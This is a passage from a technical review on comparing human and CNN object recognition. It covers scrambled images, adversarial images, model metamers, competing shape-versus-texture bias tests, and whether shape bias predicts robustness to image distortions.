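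A picture with all its pixels shuffled retains only its mixture of colours, so ResNet-50 must have used that mixture to classify such pictures, and people evidently could not. The resilience half of the rule is unlikely to identify a feature much more clearly than this. But the researchers had trained a separate copy of each network on every scrambling method and strength, using 9,469 pictures, whereas people had practised on 11 sample pictures. The result shows that colours alone can sort ten unrelated categories fairly well after suitable training, but not that a normally trained ResNet-50 depends on colour. Normally trained ResNet-50s in Burgert and colleagues' experiment lost little accuracy on greyscale photographs.

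The comparison is weaker still for "color flatten", on which ResNet-50 scored 75.7 percent while people were at chance. This transformation separates the three colour channels and unrolls each, row by row, into a single line of pixels. It removes no information, and Malik and colleagues gave the networks an additional input layer to read the lines. A fairer comparison would let people practise, or at least include the networks' scores without retraining. Malik and colleagues also ran pretrained networks on the scrambled pictures, but their main comparison with people uses the retrained ones.

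### Can behaviour reveal features at all?

A more general objection is that two systems can behave differently for superficial reasons, or alike for different reasons. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between what a system knows and what its behavior shows. For example, babies know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, but they still drop their toys because their hands are clumsy. Firestone argues that researchers should allow for similar limitations in a network before they conclude that its odd errors reflect a deep difference from people.

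One way to make the comparison fairer is to give machines human limits. Attacks that fool CNNs usually involve changes too faint for people to see. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of the networks and altered an image of a cat so that several of them classified it as a dog, it began to look like a dog to people too, at least in a brief glimpse. Another is to give people a machine's limits. A network shown a meaningless pattern must choose one of its labels, whereas a person can call it meaningless. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the participants' choices agreed with the network's more often than chance.

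The agreement shrinks under a stricter test. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed those data and found that people choosing from 48 labels agreed with the network on about 10 percent of pictures, against 2 percent by chance. None of the 335 participants agreed with it on half or more. They then ran their own experiment with ten of the pictures and four labels for each. The network, choosing from 1,000 labels, had classified one of these pictures, a glowing orange curve, as a volcano with over 99 percent confidence. When the three wrong labels came at random from the original list, people agreed with the network 49.8 percent of the time. When the wrong labels also suited the picture (lighter, missile and table lamp for the orange curve), agreement fell to 28.5 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected by chance.

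The same picture can therefore look meaningful or meaningless to people depending on which answers they can choose from. This is a problem for the resilience half of the rule, which requires a definite human failure. Human performance is also easy to overrate. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes "anthropofabulation", a bias toward judging nonhuman performance against an inflated view of human competence. Testing people under the same conditions as the network guards against both mistakes.

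Finally, Firestone suggests adapting the task to each system. People can recognise an object from a small crop of a photograph until the crop shrinks past a critical size, and then their accuracy drops abruptly. The accuracy of CNNs declined gradually on the same crops, which suggested that they recognise objects differently. But researchers had chosen those crops using human observers. On crops chosen using CNNs, the CNNs' accuracy dropped abruptly too. Firestone treats the need for different crops as a minor difference, since the process appears to be shared. But it is the main result for the question of whether people and networks use the same features, because different parts of the picture were informative for each.

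Some differences remain after all of these allowances. Firestone gives the example of nine CNNs that learned to judge whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether the shapes were the same, which people find easy. Neither sharper eyesight nor a restricted set of answers could explain this failure.

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) makes the opposite point, that similar behaviour need not mean similar mechanisms. A digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly, though the two work differently inside. The paper also describes a network that learned to classify photographs by the position of a small patch of pixels, which gave away the category. When the researchers placed the patches suitably, the network's internal responses resembled those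 of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex as closely as a normally trained network's did. This was possible because the measure compared how differently each system responded to each pair of pictures, and the researchers could position the patches to imitate those differences.

Bowers and colleagues recommend controlled experiments that change one property of the picture at a time, such as showing the same objects as photographs and as line drawings. They object to benchmarks like Brain-Score, which averages a model's results over many kinds of image alteration and so hides the effect of each. A robustness profile avoids this problem by reporting each distortion separately. But most distortions change several features at once, so a profile usually does not isolate the effect of a single feature.

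Despite this objection, behaviour can still support inferences about features. A claim about features is more modest than a claim about mechanisms, since it concerns what information a system needs and not how the system processes it. Interventions can test such claims. Both clocks show the same time, but taking out the battery stops only the digital one. More tests also rule out more explanations. Removing shape as well as texture was enough to distinguish B from C. The two observers with opposite weights and identical scores would score differently if a different method of removing texture added less noise. Someone could always invent another pair that matches on every test so far, but each new test makes the pair more contrived.

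### Model metamers

One stronger test starts from what a network ignores. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to an observer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, create the equivalent for networks, pictures that differ from a photograph but produce almost the same activity inside the network. They record the activity $f_k(x)$ that photograph $x$ evokes at stage $k$. Then they start from random noise and adjust its pixels, leaving the network's weights alone, to minimise

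$$\frac{\lVert f_k(x') - f_k(x) \rVert}{\lVert f_k(x) \rVert}.$$

The experimenters keep the result $x'$ only if its activity at stage $k$ matches the original's much more closely than the activities of random pairs of pictures match each other, and if the network gives both pictures the same label. Later stages receive only the output of stage $k$, so they treat the two pictures almost identically. People then sort these metamers into the usual 16 categories. If the network discards only information that people don't need for recognition, they should still recognise the object.

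The two-cue observers show why this test can find differences that accuracy misses. A typical cat has the numbers (1, 1) for shape and texture, which gives A a sum of 1.4. A picture with the numbers (7, −7) gives A the same sum, so it is a metamer of the cat for A. B's sum for that picture is −1.4, so B calls it an elephant, although A and B are equally accurate on ordinary pictures.

Feather and colleagues tested ten standard vision networks in this way, five of them trained on very large datasets. Metamers from early stages looked much like the originals. People recognised metamers less well with each later stage, and were near chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Training on stylised pictures, which reduces a network's preference for texture, didn't make the metamers any easier to recognise, so texture bias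 doesn't explain the difference.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though recognition was still far from perfect. But a network's robustness to attacks is a poor guide to what it discards. Among adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, p = 0.099). Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust to attacks, but people recognised the metamers of one much more easily.

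These results avoid several weaknesses of the scrambling studies, because the researchers measured human recognition and did not train the networks on metamers. The networks clearly respond to patterns that people can't use. But the results support only limited conclusions about features, for two reasons. People had trouble with the same metamers that other networks failed to recognise, so much of what a network responds to is peculiar to that network. The test also produces pictures that are far from any photograph, just as (7, −7) is far from any ordinary cat. A network might respond to the contours of a real cat and also to some noise pattern that happens to trigger the same units. The metamer shows that the network responds to both in the same way, but not that it uses noise-like detail to recognise real cats.

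The starting point and the search procedure also affect the result. When Feather and colleagues required smoother pictures, people recognised AlexNet's metamers more often, though still less often than those of an adversarially trained network. *MAME* ("multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration") describes a search guided by people's perceptual feedback.

### Conditions for the two halves of the rule

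Greater sensitivity in a network is good evidence that it relies more than people on a feature if:

- The distortion removes that feature and little else, for people and the network alike, once researchers have allowed for detail that the human eye loses anyway.
- Any edges, grain or other marks that the distortion adds do not disturb the network. Researchers can check this by adding the same marks to pictures that keep the feature.
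- Removing a rival feature, with about the same disturbance, closes or reverses the gap, and none of the scores involved is near chance or near perfect.
- The network's answers don't pile up in a few categories, or the analysis corrects for it.
- People don't have a backup cue that the network lacks.

Greater resilience is good evidence that a network uses a feature people neglect if:

- Researchers have measured how people do on the same pictures, with enough viewing time, some practice and the same choice of answers.
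- The network has not trained on the distortion or a close relative of it.
- The network keeps its lead when it receives the shared features no more sharply than people do.
- Removing the supposed feature from ordinary pictures lowers the network's accuracy and leaves people's almost unchanged. Without this step, researchers know only that the network can use the feature, and not that it normally does.

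## Do networks rely on shape or texture, and why do two tests disagree?

Two widely used tests give opposite answers for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When an image combines the shape of one category with the texture of another, the network usually picks the texture's category. When researchers instead remove one kind of information at a time, the network loses far more accuracy without local shape than without texture. Both tests are still used, sometimes together. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, tests ResNet-34s on conflicting and shuffled images. The first test measures which cue the network prefers and the second measures which features it relies on, so both results could be correct. But part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers made their images.

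### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues made the conflicting images for the same 2018 study in which they repainted ImageNet. They used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of the 16 everyday categories, and 48 texture images, three per category. The animal textures are close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles have no skin or fur, so their texture images show many bottles crowded together. They kept only source images that all four of their networks classified correctly, since a network can't classify an image by its texture if it doesn't recognise that texture.

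They merged the two with style transfer, which adjusts an image until a pretrained CNN responds to its layout as it does to the object and to its surface as it does to the texture. For the surface, the usual method compares Gram matrices. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$, then

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

shows how strongly filters $i$ and $j$ respond together. The sum over positions discards where they do so.

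The researchers had already tested silhouettes and edge drawings, on which CNNs did much worse than people. But these drawings look very different from the photographs in ImageNet, so the networks may have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. The 1,280 conflict images look more like ordinary photographs. Ten people classified them after being told there was no right or wrong answer. The table gives the share of answers that named the shape, counting only answers that named either the shape or the texture.

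| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues ran several controls. Ten more people, told to go by shape, answered almost exactly like the first group. Another ten, told to ignore the shape and name the texture, still often named the shape. The researchers also filled silhouettes with another category's texture on a white background. People again preferred shape, but the CNNs' preference for texture was weaker than before.

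### Objections to the images

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the images and the procedure. First, the texture source carries more than texture. The pattern taken from a chair, for example, includes pieces of the chair's outline and colour. Second, style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, which gives a CNN more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category. Third, people answered by clicking on icons that show the outlines of objects, which may have biased them towards shape.

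The objection about the background is the best supported, since the CNNs' texture preference weakened when the texture stayed inside the silhouette. The two-cue observers from the previous section show how much it could matter. Observer A gives shape a weight of 0.8 and texture 0.6. A picture with a cat's shape (+1) and an elephant's texture (−1) gives an average sum of 0.2, so A answers "cat" 58 percent of the time. If the extra texture in the background doubles the texture signal to −2, the average sum becomes

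$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times (-2) = -0.4,$$

and A answers "cat" only 34 percent of the time. Yet A relies more on shape than on texture, and loses more accuracy without it. An observer can therefore rely mostly on shape and still fail the cue-conflict test, if the images contain more texture evidence than ordinary photographs do.

The icons are harder to assess, because nobody seems to have repeated the conflict test with written labels. People who tried to name the texture often named the shape instead. The icons were on the screen then too, but a simpler explanation is that people couldn't make out the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both categories in the conflict images. They got the shape right 78 percent of the time and the texture only 42 percent. The 2018 participants had recognised nearly all of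 the original texture images, so style transfer is probably the main reason the textures were hard to recognise.

This damage may affect networks less, because style transfer defines texture by a CNN's responses. If so, the images contain textures that CNNs can recognize and people often can't, and the gap between 95.9 and 22.1 percent overstates the difference in preference. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Kim and colleagues also found images that fail in the other direction, such as a keyboard covered in elephant skin, where the keyboard's shape is almost invisible.

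### Objections to the score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it ignores how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. Kim and colleagues note that a network that names the shape on 8 percent of images and the texture on 2 percent gets the same score as one that names them on 80 and 20 percent. In their comparison of ResNet-50s, one trained on strongly altered adversarial images had a shape bias of about 74 percent, compared with 22 percent for an ordinary one. But the adversarially trained network recognised shapes less well than the ordinary one on a separate test with plain outline drawings, described below.

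They also object that the usual procedure lets a network choose only among the 16 categories, although it trained on 1,000 classes. When CNNs could give any of the 1,000 answers, on average they chose the shape's category for only 4 percent of the conflict images, the texture's category for 21 percent, and neither for the rest.

Restricting the answers changes the shape bias only slightly. Kim and colleagues list 14 CNNs of different designs under both procedures. The restriction raises the shape bias of 13 of them by 1 to 6 points, with ResNet-50 going from 19 to 22 percent, and lowers that of InceptionV3 from 56 to 50 percent. The other 13 prefer texture under either procedure. The objection is therefore important for measuring how well networks recognise the shapes, but it does not overturn the finding that most CNNs prefer texture on these images.

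Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It uses ten ImageNet categories that people identify mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they identify mainly by texture, such as strawberry. Shape pictures show white contours on black, and texture pictures consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. For each picture, the researchers note the rank $r_i$ of the correct label in the network's ordering of all its labels, and then average the reciprocals:

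$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

The correct answer scores 1 if the network ranks it first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. The ordinary ResNet-50 has a sensitivity of 0.56 to shape and 0.57 to texture. Texture therefore makes up about half of the total, compared with 78 percent in the cue-conflict test.

This is a cleaner measurement, and people can do the task, with 99 percent accuracy on shapes and 87 percent on textures. The share that Kim and colleagues call a preference reflects how well a network recognises ten categories from contours and ten others from surface patterns. Shape and texture never compete in the test, so this is not a cue preference in the sense used here. The result also depends on the choice of categories. With less distinctive ones, training methods designed to encourage the use of shape no longer raised the shape score significantly.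 Kim and colleagues take this as a reason to choose distinctive categories, but it also means that a ratio near one half for these 20 categories may not hold for the other 980 or so.

### Removing one kind of information at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided the competition between cues by removing only one kind of information from each of their 800 photographs. They removed "global shape" by cutting the photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the tiles, and "local shape" by doing the same with a six-by-six grid. To remove texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces without blurring strong edges. They removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale.

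Twenty people each saw all 800 photographs once, for 200 milliseconds each, with a randomly chosen version of each photograph. They clicked on a written category name or on "not clear". The table shows retained accuracy for people, for the ResNet-50 trained with the basic recipe, and for a ViT trained with CLIP's method.

| Removed | People | ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 97% | 83% | 96% |
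| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 76% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 95% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. They suggest that the texture answers in the cue-conflict test may also have come from local shape, carried along with the texture. ResNet-50 is more fragile than people on all four alterations, and fine shuffling harms both the most. By the reasoning about two-cue observers, a deficit on every alteration is more typical of a general weakness with altered pictures than of different cue weights. People's scores are too close to perfect on three of the four alterations for the comparison to show more than that.

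Several choices in the study affect the numbers, including the scoring rule. A network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category a total probability above 0.5, while people only had to pick that category. With the usual rule, which accepts the most probable category, ResNet-50 keeps 36 percent instead of 28 under fine shuffling. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent CNN, rises from 65 to 75 percent, almost level with people. The order of the four alterations stays the same for ResNet-50.

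The photographs also favour one type of network, because the researchers chose most of them by a ResNet-50's confidence. Such pictures probably contain plenty of whatever that network uses, so it can still recognise them after losing some of it. Burgert and colleagues also analysed all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and ResNet-50 kept on average 62 percent of its accuracy after texture removal and 24 percent after local shape removal. Texture removal does much more harm here than on the 800 pictures, though the finer classes also make the task harder. Local shape removal still does more harm than texture removal in 88 percent of classes. The exceptions include corn, zebra, guacamole and spider's web, which have distinctive surfaces.

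Burgert and colleagues also tested how much of the harm from shuffling comes from the edges between blocks. They copied the two-pixel-wide borders from a shuffled picture onto the intact one. With an eight-by-eight grid, ResNet-50 kept 54 percent of its accuracy with the borders alone and 7 percent with full shuffling. They correctly conclude that the borders can't explain the whole effect, but ResNet-50 lost 46 points with the borders alone, about half of the 93 it lost with full shuffling. ConvNeXtV2 lost only 9 points to the borders. The borders also interrupt some contours, so not all of the 46 points are due to unfamiliar edges. Even so, a good part of ResNet-50's apparent need for local shape may be a reaction to the added edges.

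Shuffling in a six-by-six grid also probably does not separate local shape from texture. The tiles are about 37 pixels wide. BagNet-33, which recognises ImageNet photographs from unordered patches, uses patches 33 pixels wide, and only about 2 percent of the possible patch positions lie entirely inside one tile. The rest would contain pieces from different parts of the picture. Fine shuffling should therefore badly disrupt even a network that ignores how the parts fit together, if its patches are about this size. ResNet-50's large loss shows that it needs intact regions larger than many of those left after shuffling, but not whether it uses contours or surface patterns inside those regions.

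The answer also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. Removing colour greatly reduced performance on most of the medical collections, while removing texture did so on the aerial and satellite collections, probably because fields and residential areas look like textures from above.

### Comparing equal amounts of damage

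When researchers remove information from images, a network's loss of accuracy depends on how much it uses that information and on how much of it they removed. Burgert and colleagues measured what their alterations left, using fine detail for texture and edges for shape. The bilateral filter left 52 percent of the texture and 80 percent of the shape, while fine shuffling left all of the texture but only 18 percent of the shape. Shuffling therefore removed a much larger share of the shape than the filter did of the texture, if the two percentages are comparable at all.

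Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that one can't. Shifting a photograph sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the scores for edges but does nothing to the object. They therefore propose a common scale, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which measures how much harder it becomes to tell the categories apart. The calculation has four steps:

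1. Shrink each picture to 128 by 128 pixels, and divide it into 21 overlapping regions: the whole picture, its four quarters and its 16 sixteenths.
2. In each region and colour channel, use wavelets (short wave patterns) to measure how strongly light and dark vary at each fineness and direction. This gives one long list of numbers for each picture.
3. Using the undistorted pictures only, compress each list to at most 512 numbers. Then find the 15 or fewer axes along which the 16 categories lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each category.
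4. Place the distorted pictures on the same axes, and compare how well the categories separate before and after.

If $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the position of picture $i$, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ the average position of the $n_k$ pictures in category $k$, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the average of all pictures, then the separation between categories and the spread within them are

$$S_B = \sum_k n_k \lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_k - \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert^2, \qquad S_W = \sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert \mathbf{z}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}_k \rVert^2.$$

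Their ratio is $J = S_B / S_W$, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The index is

$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{cond}}}{J_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $J_{\text{cond}}$ belongs to the distorted pictures and $J_{\text{clean}}$ to the undistorted ones. If blur reduces $J$ from 4 to 3, for instance, the SDI is 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues built a set of 800 photographs following Burgert and colleagues' procedure. They removed texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape with grid distortion, which moves the points of a grid and stretches the picture smoothly between them. Unlike shuffling, grid distortion creates no block edges. They tested five ImageNet-trained CNNs at many strengths of each distortion and plotted retained accuracy against the SDI. Wherever the two distortions' SDI ranges overlapped, all five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur than under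 grid distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

The matching explains less of this reversal than it seems to. Jiang and colleagues also report retained accuracy at one fixed strength per distortion, chosen without using the SDI.

| CNN | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64% | 72% |
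| ConvNeXt | 64% | 75% |
| InceptionV3 | 67% | 70% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71% | 72% |
| EfficientNet | 75% | 73% |

Four of the five CNNs already lose more to blur here, so matching changed the order only for EfficientNet. Most of the difference from the earlier study must come from the distortions. Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept 80 percent under the bilateral filter and 28 percent under fine shuffling, against 64 and 72 percent here, a difference of 16 points for texture and 44 for shape. The networks and scoring rules may also differ somewhat, but grid distortion is much milder for a CNN than fine shuffling.

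Grid distortion may be milder for shape as well. Jiang and colleagues show that it lowers the two edge scores from 1, the score of an undistorted picture, to 0.22 and 0.02. But they introduced their index because a harmless shift of five pixels also lowers these scores. A cat with a bent outline is still cat-shaped, and we can't tell from the low scores how much of its shape is lost. Blur softens outlines as well as surfaces. It lowered the edge scores to 0.79 and 0.57, so some of the accuracy lost under blur may be due to lost shape.

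The index depends on wavelet features that are fixed by hand. A distortion could ruin these features while leaving an object that people or CNNs recognise easily, so equal SDI means equal damage only as measured by these features. Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other measures of category separation, which suggests that the formula for $J$ matters little, but other features might still give a different answer.

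A less obvious problem is that Jiang and colleagues found the axes with the same 800 pictures that they used to calculate $J_{\text{clean}}$. With up to 512 numbers per picture and only 800 pictures, the procedure can find axes that separate these particular photographs by luck. A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. If all 512 numbers were pure noise, with no information about the categories, the ratio on the pictures used for fitting would still be about

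$$J \approx \frac{512}{800 - 16 - 512 - 1} \approx 1.9,$$

whereas 800 new pictures would give about 0.02. (This assumes that the fit uses all 512 numbers and nothing to guard against overfitting.) Real photographs do contain category information, so the effect on the actual $J_{\text{clean}}$ is unknown. But any distortion that moves the pictures off their fitted positions will raise the SDI, even if it leaves the categories just as easy to tell apart. Blur and grid distortion may do this at different rates, and then equal SDI would not mean equal damage. Fitting the axes on other photographs from the same categories would remove the problem.

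Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the distortions, models, images and features they used. Their study had no human observers on the classification task, so it can't show whether CNNs rely on texture more than people do. At the fixed strengths, four of the five ViTs also kept less accuracy under blur than under grid distortion, though for two of them the difference was less than a percentage point. The fifth, DeiT3, kept 93 percent under blur and 85 percent under grid distortion.

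### Kayyam's case that the tests agree

Another reply is that the two kinds of test do not conflict. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, the slides for a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) argues that background texture distorts the cue-conflict test and that suppression leaves behind some of the information it is meant to remove. Kayyam therefore made a much simpler set of images, each 28 by 28 pixels, and used it for both tests.

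Each picture contains either a square filled with a striped grating or a circle filled with dots, at a random size and position on a neutral background. Shape and texture always go together in the 5,000 training pictures, so a network could solve the task with either. Kayyam trained four kinds of network from scratch, ten times each: a CNN, a ViT, a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a network whose architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours) and a sparse CNN, in which only a few units respond at a time. There were four kinds of test picture: shape and texture paired as in training, the pairing swapped, shape missing, and texture missing.

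All the networks were nearly perfect on the usual pairing of shape and texture. When Kayyam swapped the textures, accuracy collapsed because the networks followed the texture rather than the shape. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Cue conflict and suppression thus both showed a texture bias in these networks. Kayyam concludes that CNNs have this bias because of convolution and pooling, and that more data will not remove it.

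The experiment supports the claim that the tests can agree. It is also a better test of inductive bias than most, since both cues predict the label perfectly and the network can rely on either. But the agreement may depend on how simple the pictures are. A grating and a dot pattern look different in any small area, while a circle and a square of unknown size and position differ mainly at their corners. Hermann and colleagues' experiments with artificial data showed that networks tend to rely on the easier of two equally good cues, which here is probably texture. A square with a barely visible grating might well have led to the opposite result in both tests.

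Convolution may not fully explain the reliance on texture, because the MLP also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam notes that an MLP has no spatial bias, so any reliance on texture must come from the data. The data may also explain much of the CNN's result. The sparse CNN used shape more than the ordinary CNN on the squares and circles, but it did no better on textured versions of two standard datasets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

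### Which disagreements remain

Much of the dispute concerns what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues define it as an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere, so a crowd of bottles can be a texture even though each bottle has an outline. Burgert and colleagues define it as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of parts as shape. A network that recognises a bottle by a piece of its neck will therefore show a texture bias under the older definition but rely on local shape under the newer one. In the abstract of *Position*, Kayyam says that evidence for shape bias usually reflects reliance on local fragments rather than on the overall structure of objects. Burgert and colleagues likewise found that ResNet-50 depends more on small regions than on the arrangement of large ones, so the two accounts largely agree on the finding but give it opposite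 labels.

Neither definition covers all the cues people use to see shape. Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* that contours inside an object, shading and shadows also convey shape, and that many tests use only the outer contour. They still describe networks as more biased towards texture than people are.

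The cue conflict and suppression results also don't contradict each other. Observer A relied more on shape but usually named the texture in a picture with extra texture. The same ResNet-50 can have both a 22 percent shape bias and 80 percent retained accuracy after texture removal, since neither figure implies the other.

By contrast, Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues have a factual disagreement about whether CNNs depend more on shape or texture. Both claim to measure feature reliance, and they used similar photographs and networks. Their measurements are compatible, because fine shuffling and grid distortion are different treatments, but neither study can settle which conclusion about reliance is right. Burgert and colleagues had no common scale for the damage done by different distortions, and the scale that Jiang and colleagues used may not be fair to both shuffling and grid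 distortion. A decisive experiment would apply the bilateral filter, blur, shuffling and grid distortion to the same photographs, test people as well as networks, and fit the damage scale on other photographs.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's results count against Kayyam's claim that the texture preference comes from the architecture. Their CNNs learned shape at least as easily as texture when shape was the correct answer. Geirhos and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 percent by training it on repainted pictures, without changing the architecture. Kayyam replies that such training changes a network's behaviour but not its mechanism, so the bias returns when the images change. The experiment with squares and circles doesn't test this reply, because none of its networks were trained on data that favoured shape.

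## Does a network's measured bias predict which distortions it withstands?

Inferring which features a network uses from its robustness profile assumes that networks with different biases have different profiles. Researchers can test this by measuring a bias separately, usually with the cue-conflict test, and checking whether it predicts which distortions a network withstands. Most of the evidence uses shape bias, which is an imperfect measure because it reflects which cues a network prefers rather than which features it relies on.

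### Training on repainted photographs

The best-known evidence for a link comes from a 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, who raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 percent by training it on repainted ImageNet photographs. The network withstood almost every distortion except blur better than an ordinary ResNet-50, although it had never trained on any of them. This was surprising because networks trained on one distortion usually gain little on others. Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that noise, rain and snow easily corrupt local texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable.

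The results on ImageNet-C are less tidy. The table gives corruption errors, where lower is better.

| Distortion | Ordinary photographs | Repainted only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 79.8 | 71.2 | 66.2 |
| Reduced contrast | 71.4 | 63.6 | 66.4 |
| Pixelation | 76.9 | 72.9 | 61.9 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 74.7 | 88.8 | 69.6 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 90.9 | 80.5 |
| Changed brightness | 56.6 | 79.0 | 57.8 |
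| JPEG compression | 76.8 | 89.3 | 69.7 |
| All 15 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 69.3 |

The network trained only on repainted pictures improved on ten distortions and got worse on five, and its average was slightly worse than the ordinary network's. Training on both repainted and ordinary pictures helped on 13 of the 15, all except zoom blur and brightness. Yet Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, later measured the shape bias of the network trained on both at about one third, much weaker than the 0.81 of the network trained only on repainted pictures.

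The comparison is difficult partly because the network trained only on repainted pictures classifies just 60 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76 percent for the ordinary network. Retained accuracy, the share of its accuracy on ordinary photographs that a network keeps on distorted ones, adjusts for this difference. On Gavrikov and Keuper's figures, which cover 19 distortions, the repainted-only network keeps 66 percent of its accuracy, the network trained on both kinds of picture keeps 63 percent, and the ordinary network keeps 54 percent. This order follows shape bias. The results for these three networks therefore support or contradict a link between shape bias and robustness, depending on how one expresses the loss of accuracy.

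Repainting the training pictures makes texture useless as a clue to the category, which pushes the network to rely on shape, but it also makes the pictures far more varied in appearance. Either change could produce the robustness.

### Separating style from shape

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) designed an experiment to separate the two. They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet categories, using images built from photographs, edge maps (black-and-white drawings of the contours) and the styles of paintings. An edge map keeps shape and discards texture, but adds no variety of style. In one version, the superposition, they averaged a stylised edge map with the original photograph.

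One network trained only on photographs. Each of the others trained first on its own kind of picture, then on a mixture of that kind and ordinary photographs. All of them ended with about 87 percent accuracy on undistorted pictures, so unequal baseline accuracy can't explain the differences between them. The shape column gives the number of answers that named the shape on 100 conflict images.

| Training pictures | Shape answers | Accuracy on 15 distortions |
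|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 71.6% |
| Superposition | 22 | 79.0% |

In the first four rows, which are directly comparable, adding painting styles raised accuracy on distorted pictures by 13 points when the content was a photograph and by 10 points when it was an edge map. Replacing photographs with edge maps greatly increased the number of shape answers but lowered accuracy by 3 points without style and 6 points with it. Across all six networks, the rank correlation between shape answers and accuracy is about −0.14.

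Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles make a network robust and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. They suggest that the most useful training pictures vary a lot but still resemble photographs. The styles don't have to come from paintings, since styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well. With 200 categories, and with three other CNN architectures, the network trained on edge maps and then stylised photographs again had more shape bias but was less robust than the one trained on stylised photographs.

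The experiment shows that a strong shape preference isn't enough for robustness. It is weaker evidence that shape never helps, because training on edge maps gives a network an unusual kind of shape preference. A network that relies on thin contours may fail when noise breaks them up, while one that uses an object's broad outline might not.

In a second experiment, Mummadi and colleagues took the network trained on photographs, froze its filters, and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift the signals between layers. Retraining these on a particular distortion raised accuracy from 43 to 77 percent on Gaussian blur and from 61 to 83 percent on speckle noise. Retraining them on stylised photographs raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network evidently already had usable features but gave them little weight, so a poor score under blur doesn't mean that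 a network lacks features that survive blur.

### Forty-eight versions of one network

Gavrikov and Keuper looked for the link in a larger set of 48 ResNet-50s, all trained only on ImageNet data, so that neither architecture nor extra photographs could explain the differences between them. Fifteen were adversarially trained at various strengths. The others included networks trained on heavily altered images, networks pretrained without labels, and networks trained with newer recipes.

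Besides shape bias, the researchers measured two spectral biases, the accuracy a network retains on low-pass filtered pictures and on high-pass filtered pictures. They also measured the critical band, the range of frequencies in which noise disrupts recognition. They changed the original masking test to use all 50,000 validation pictures and all 1,000 categories, and to correct for networks that already fail at low contrast.

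Gavrikov and Keuper correlated each bias with four kinds of accuracy. The table shows their rank correlations for one of these, which averages accuracy over ImageNet-C, a set of ten other distortions, and a collection of naturally difficult photographs.

| Bias | All 48 | 15 adversarially trained | Other 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | −0.53 | −0.91 | Not significant |
| Low-frequency bias | Not significant | −0.91 | 0.48 |
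| High-frequency bias | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Width of critical band | −0.76 | −0.62 | −0.54 |
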